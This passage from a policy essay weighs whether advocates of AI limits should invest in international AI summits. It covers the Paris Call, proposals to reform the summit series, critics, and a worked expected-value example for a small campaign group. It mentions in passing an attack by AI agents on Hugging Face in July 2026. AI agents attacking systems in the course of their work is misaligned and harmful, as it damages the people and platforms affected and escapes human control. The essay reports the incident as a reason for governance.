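As of the end of November 2026, the next chance to add detail was the G20 summit of large economies, scheduled for 14 and 15 December at a resort near Miami owned by Trump's family, according to WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026). Trump and Xi were due to meet there for the fourth time that year, with tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce still to settle.

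The G20 itself is unlikely to produce limits on AI. The American hosts have cut 16 working groups to four tracks and placed AI under innovation, beside deregulation and plentiful energy, according to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*. As early as July, sources told Patrick (2026) that Washington saw the summit largely as a setting for Trump and Xi to meet (*G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*). If the two presidents publish anything on AI there, a definition of an AI incident and a named office in each capital would be more useful than another sentence about human control.

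## Should people who want limits on AI invest in summit diplomacy?

People who want limits on AI disagree about whether the summits are worth their time, and they have more alternatives than they had in 2023. In November 2026 alone, President Macron held a remote meeting of governments and companies on AI safety, the UN co-hosted a summit on the same subject in Barbados, and Trump and Xi discussed guardrails in Shenzhen. These meetings were separate from the summit series, which continues in Geneva in June 2027 and in the United Arab Emirates in 2028.

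### Staying in

*Do AI summits work?* (2026), from the British foreign policy institute Chatham House, reports a view among unnamed AI governance experts that "an imperfect summit is better than no summit at all". Alanoca and Okolo act on much the same view. After harshly criticising the New Delhi summit, they asked for a better one in Geneva rather than a boycott. They want civil society groups to help design the agenda, and they want help with visas and costs for participants who need it. They also want better dates, since the New Delhi summit clashed with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan.

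The best reasons for staying involved are that the summits still attract both leading AI powers, that a fixed date gives officials and companies a deadline, and that a forum is hard to restart once it lapses. Events in 2026 weakened the first and third reasons. Washington and Beijing now have their own dialogue, and the November meetings showed that a willing host can gather governments outside the series. The deadline argument holds up better, because companies did publish safety frameworks in time for Paris. But a deadline only helps if there is something to finish by then, and governments set no task for dangerous models in either Paris or New Delhi.

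An approaching summit can also help a small group be heard elsewhere. ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit* records that Daniel Stauffacher, the Swiss foundation's founder, spoke about extreme AI risks and the road to Geneva at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen on 4 November 2026. China's internet regulator was one of the bodies that invited him. Few organisations of that size get to raise these risks with Chinese officials, and the Geneva summit gave Stauffacher a reason to do so.

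### Rebuilding the series

Velasco and colleagues propose splitting the summits into two tracks. In the first, a fixed core of countries would deal only with the governance of the most advanced AI, and leading developers would take part, perhaps as observers. In the second, the host would choose the subjects and most of the guests. Political declarations would come mainly from the first track, so a host could no longer drop dangerous models from the text by picking a different theme.

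They would also keep a small team in place from one summit to the next, choose hosts two years ahead, and have the previous, current and next hosts plan the agenda together. Ministers and specialists would meet between the annual summits to check progress on earlier promises. For people who want limits, these progress checks are the most valuable proposal, because the AI declarations lack the scheduled reviews that Soviet dissidents could look forward to after Helsinki.

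The proposed core group has 16 members, including the United States, China, the EU and the United Arab Emirates. Only core members could host, and Switzerland is not one, so the rules would have kept the 2027 summit out of Geneva. This is awkward because the proposal also calls for neutral venues that the major AI powers would be willing to attend.

Governments have taken up a little of this. By February 2026 they had hosts for 2027 and 2028, and the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, said he looked forward to working with the Emirates, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026). But the series still has no permanent team or core membership. Velasco and colleagues conceded that political will was a bigger problem than design, and that strict rules might put off leaders who want to shape their own event. A core group that included the United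 States would be unlikely to agree on thresholds while the American government rejects global governance of AI. A small secretariat could at least record what each government had promised, which would cost little and help critics.

Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet also favoured two tracks, in RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*. If that failed, they suggested a new forum modelled on the 1955 Geneva conference on peaceful uses of atomic energy, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War shared technical knowledge. They hoped that talking about benefits would give rivals a harmless reason to meet, and that they would in time discuss dangers too. But a forum that spreads a technology to make it safer may also add a competitor. The president of the 1955 conference, Homi Bhabha, led India's atomic programme, and in 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor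 that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

### Smaller meetings

Chatham House considered the New Delhi summit too crowded to produce a meaningful agreement. It proposes that governments, scientists and campaigners work out solutions in expert or regional meetings and then take them to large gatherings, an approach it calls "splintering to scale". Scientists from rival countries can often agree on findings when their governments can't agree on policy. Chatham House also wants advocates to prepare plans for a crisis, because a serious accident may happen before there are any international rules. Officials who need a response within days are likely to adopt a plan that already exists.

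This argument for leaving the summits is weaker than it first appears, because Chatham House's proposal still needs a large meeting at the end. Chatham House also says that many international efforts are "a non-starter" without Washington and Beijing, and that problem applies to small meetings too.

The best support for investing in summit diplomacy is the Paris Call, which nine governments and nine companies signed on 9 November 2026. The published text, Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), names loss of control and help with biological weapons among the risks. The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their tests in a standard format. This small group accepted much stronger language than the 92 endorsers of the New Delhi declaration had nine months earlier. Agreements that start with few signatories can also gain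 more. Two weeks later, Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* reported that 17 states and 10 developers backed the Paris Call, and that 32 states and the European Commission backed a separate call by Norway and Finland for the control of frontier models.

Neither the United States nor China was among the first nine governments to accept the wording, but the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did accept it. At Seoul, Chinese companies had similarly accepted wording that their government had not.

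### Refusing to take part in weak texts

In *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, called the 2025 summit "coordination against AI Safety" and its statement "actively worse than nothing". He thought that Britain was right to refuse to sign, and that there was no hope left of using the summits to coordinate on safety.

Mowshowitz's case against the summit is stronger than his case against the statement. The hosts sidelined the scientific report and the companies' safety frameworks, and several leaders promised there to move quickly on AI. It is harder to show that the statement did damage, because hardly anyone has cited it to defend a policy of racing on AI. Mowshowitz also credits the summits with the safety frameworks, which he named as their likely concrete legacy.

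Mowshowitz gave four conditions for relying on voluntary promises: few enough companies to hold responsible, companies willing to cooperate, a way to see what they are doing, and a government able and willing to step in before it is too late. In February 2025 he thought only the first roughly held. It has since become easier to see what companies are doing, because the EU and California require developers to report serious incidents. The US government showed in 2026 that it could get a model withdrawn, though it has no settled rules for doing so. Legislators and officials brought about these changes, which is a stronger reason to work on laws than anything Mowshowitz wrote about the Paris summit.

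### Those who welcome the change of subject

In *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, MacCarthy (2025) argued that talk of extinction had always distracted from real dangers, listing disinformation, cyberattacks, and chemical or biological weapons made by people without expertise. In his view, the word "safety" made government testers look like believers in science fiction, so dropping it would protect their work. He therefore wished that the United States and Britain had signed the Paris statement, to confirm that governments no longer took existential risk seriously.

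Part of this has held up, as both countries' institutes survived under new names and kept testing for the dangers he cared about. But the statement he wanted them to sign does not mention weapons, so it would have done little about the dangers on his own list. He also treated loss of human control as far-fetched. The AI agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 did not come close to threatening human survival, but it made control a practical problem for the testers he wanted to protect. Four months later, OpenAI and Microsoft signed a text that names loss of control as a risk.

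Governments that are catching up in AI have a good reason to prefer summits about access. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes a cycle in which poorer countries depend on systems built elsewhere, have little say over the rules, and fall further behind. Only 27 percent of people in low-income countries use the internet, and the United States has almost half of the world's data centres.

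People who want limits have a practical reason to take this seriously, because these governments make up most of the signatories. Some of them want limits too. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* reports that Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants to make the power to switch off an AI system a condition of buying it. Buyers can refuse to purchase, which gives them more influence over developers than a declaration would. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants at the Barbados summit asked for both shared regional computing power and an initiative to keep frontier models under human control. The danger in combining these requests is that a later host may keep the one for access and drop the one for control.

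### What engagement costs

The most obvious drawback is the time and money summits take. Geneva is one of the world's most expensive cities, and a group with three employees can spend several months preparing for a two-day meeting. NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026) reports that the UN telecommunications agency will hold its AI for Good summit back-to-back with the governments' summit, so a group can save something by attending both in one trip.

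A respected scientist or campaigner may also lend legitimacy to a weak text, mostly by endorsing it rather than by attending the summit. Britain took part in the Paris summit without signing its statement, and a campaign group can likewise take part in a consultation and criticise the result. But attending can still lend some legitimacy. Alanoca and Okolo complained that in New Delhi "the optics of inclusion masked a more selective reality", meaning that the hosts benefited from the presence of people they kept away from the main discussions.

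A participant that leaves could also lose its place in the drafting. This may matter for a government, because officials can change a draft only if they receive it. But the United States and Britain apparently lost nothing at the next summit after refusing to sign the Paris statement. A small organisation usually has no role in drafting to lose. It would give up contact with officials and other groups, but much of that contact happens at side events such as AI Safety Connect, which it could still attend while ignoring the official programme.

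### A worked example

Suppose a three-person campaign group must decide how to spend the next year. It could work on national legislation, technical standards for testing models, or the Geneva summit. The numbers below are invented, and the group should replace them with its own.

- A national law that makes frontier developers test their models and report serious incidents is worth 100 points. The group has a 3 percent chance of making the difference between getting the law and not getting it.
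- A technical standard that regulators actually use is worth 30 points, and the group's chance of making the difference is 6 percent, because few campaigners attend standards committees.
- A strong summit text is worth 400 points if it later leads to rules in several countries, and nothing if it does not. The group has a 2 percent chance of making the difference between a strong text and a weak one.
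- Summit work costs half a point in legitimacy, because the group's presence may help a weak text look respectable.

Let *q* be the chance that a strong text later leads to rules. The expected value of a year of summit work is then

0.02 × 400 × *q* − 0.5 = 8*q* − 0.5.

| Option | Calculation | Expected points |
|---|---|---|
| National legislation | 0.03 × 100 | 3.0 |
| Technical standards | 0.06 × 30 | 1.8 |
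| Summit, if *q* is 25% | 8 × 0.25 − 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Summit, if *q* is 50% | 8 × 0.50 − 0.5 | 3.5 |

Summit work beats legislation only if *q* is above about 44 percent, and it beats standards only if *q* is above about 29 percent. Older declarations gained force only under conditions that the AI summits mostly lack, so an estimate of 44 percent for *q* seems too optimistic. On these assumptions, the group should spend its year on legislation.

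The answer depends on the country. A national law would do less in a country without a frontier developer. If it were worth under 60 points there instead of 100, standards would become the best choice, and summit diplomacy would need only the lower figure of 29 percent to beat them.

The group could also combine the options by spending a tenth of its year sending proposed wording to the Swiss organisers and its own government. It would endorse nothing, so the legitimacy penalty would disappear. This would take 0.3 points away from its work on the law. With *q* at 25 percent, a strong text is worth 100 points, so the effort is worthwhile if it raises the chance of one by more than 0.3 percentage points. A tenth of the full-year effect would be too little, at 0.2 percentage points. But early, well-drafted wording probably achieves more than the same number of hours in conference halls, and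 if it achieved a quarter of the full effect, the gain would be 0.5 percentage points. A small, early effort on the summit can therefore be sensible even for a group that should not make it its main work.

### Requests that make a text harder to use as cover

A government can use a summit text to deflect criticism only if nobody can show that its conduct falls short of the text. This would be easier to show if the text named a risk, set a date for review and required reporting, and people who want limits on AI could ask for all three. The Paris Call names a risk and partly meets the request for a reporting duty.

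| Request | Wording in the Paris Call | What to ask for in Geneva |
|---|---|---|
| Named risk | Misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control | The same dangers, with a level of capability at which governments would require extra safeguards |
| Dated review | None | A published account from each government before the 2028 summit, and a session there to discuss the accounts |
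| Reporting duty | Publication of non-sensitive test results, but no firm duty on incidents | A definition of a serious incident and a number of days for telling other governments |

On incidents, the signatories only recognised the value of stronger reporting and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) noted that the French announcement included no timetable or sanctions. A government could therefore sign the Paris Call and do nothing for two years without having to explain why.

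If the Geneva hosts accept only one of the three, the reporting duty is probably the most valuable. The Bletchley signatories named grave risks, and later hosts stopped mentioning them. A new host can also easily cancel a review. But incident reports give journalists, courts and legislators facts they can still use if the next host loses interest. California already imposes such a duty on developers, so a government could not easily call it unworkable.

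Fewer governments would sign a declaration with stronger wording, and the United States would perhaps be among those that refused. The hosts could publish a broad text on access for everyone to sign and a narrower one on dangerous models for those willing to sign it, as Velasco and colleagues' two tracks would allow. A short list of signatories would at least show which governments had declined.

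### Geneva in 2027 and the Emirates in 2028

The Swiss government has set the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity for all, and "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) describes this framework as open enough to include new developments. The word "use" is still a problem for people who want limits, because it directs attention to whoever operates a system, while the most serious Bletchley warnings were about what developers were building. Campaigners could ask the organisers to write "development and use".

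Switzerland has some advantages as a host. It has no leading frontier developer to protect, and its delegate for the summit is Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN for ten years. In *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the Swiss government put the cost of the main event at about 6 million Swiss francs and promised that sponsors would not influence the agenda or political results. It has also opened its preparatory consultations to civil society.

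ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap GenAI Zurich Checkpoint Report* (2026) found that participants wanted the summit to "move beyond declarations" and were frustrated with principles that nobody carries out, which matches the argument for reform. It also presents the lack of investors in Swiss inventions as a problem and suggests using the preparations to interest financial markets. Macron's summit showed how easily attracting investment can become a summit's main aim.

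Advocates have less time than the summit date suggests. If work on the Geneva text follows the timetable that EU officials followed before the 2025 Paris summit, it will start at the end of March 2027, and drafts will be under discussion by late May. A group that first presents its requests on 21 June would then be too late to change the text.

The Emirates have not published an agenda for 2028. WAM's *Noura Al Kaabi participates in Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026) gives some idea of their interests. It reports that Al Kaabi, a minister of state, spoke at the Barbados summit about local languages, education, heritage and the country's own Falcon models. The Emirates are also investing heavily in the race, through Stargate and the planned French data centres, so they have an obvious reason to prefer a summit about growth. Their record as a climate host is more encouraging, since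 governments in Dubai agreed to call for a move away from fossil fuels despite the host's oil interests.

The best use of the Geneva summit may therefore be to put an item on the agenda of the next one, in the Emirates. If governments agree in 2027 to report on incidents and to discuss the reports in 2028, the Emirates could avoid that discussion only by cancelling it openly, and critics could ask why. Without such an agreement, a small organisation would have little reason to spend more than a few days on the 2028 summit.
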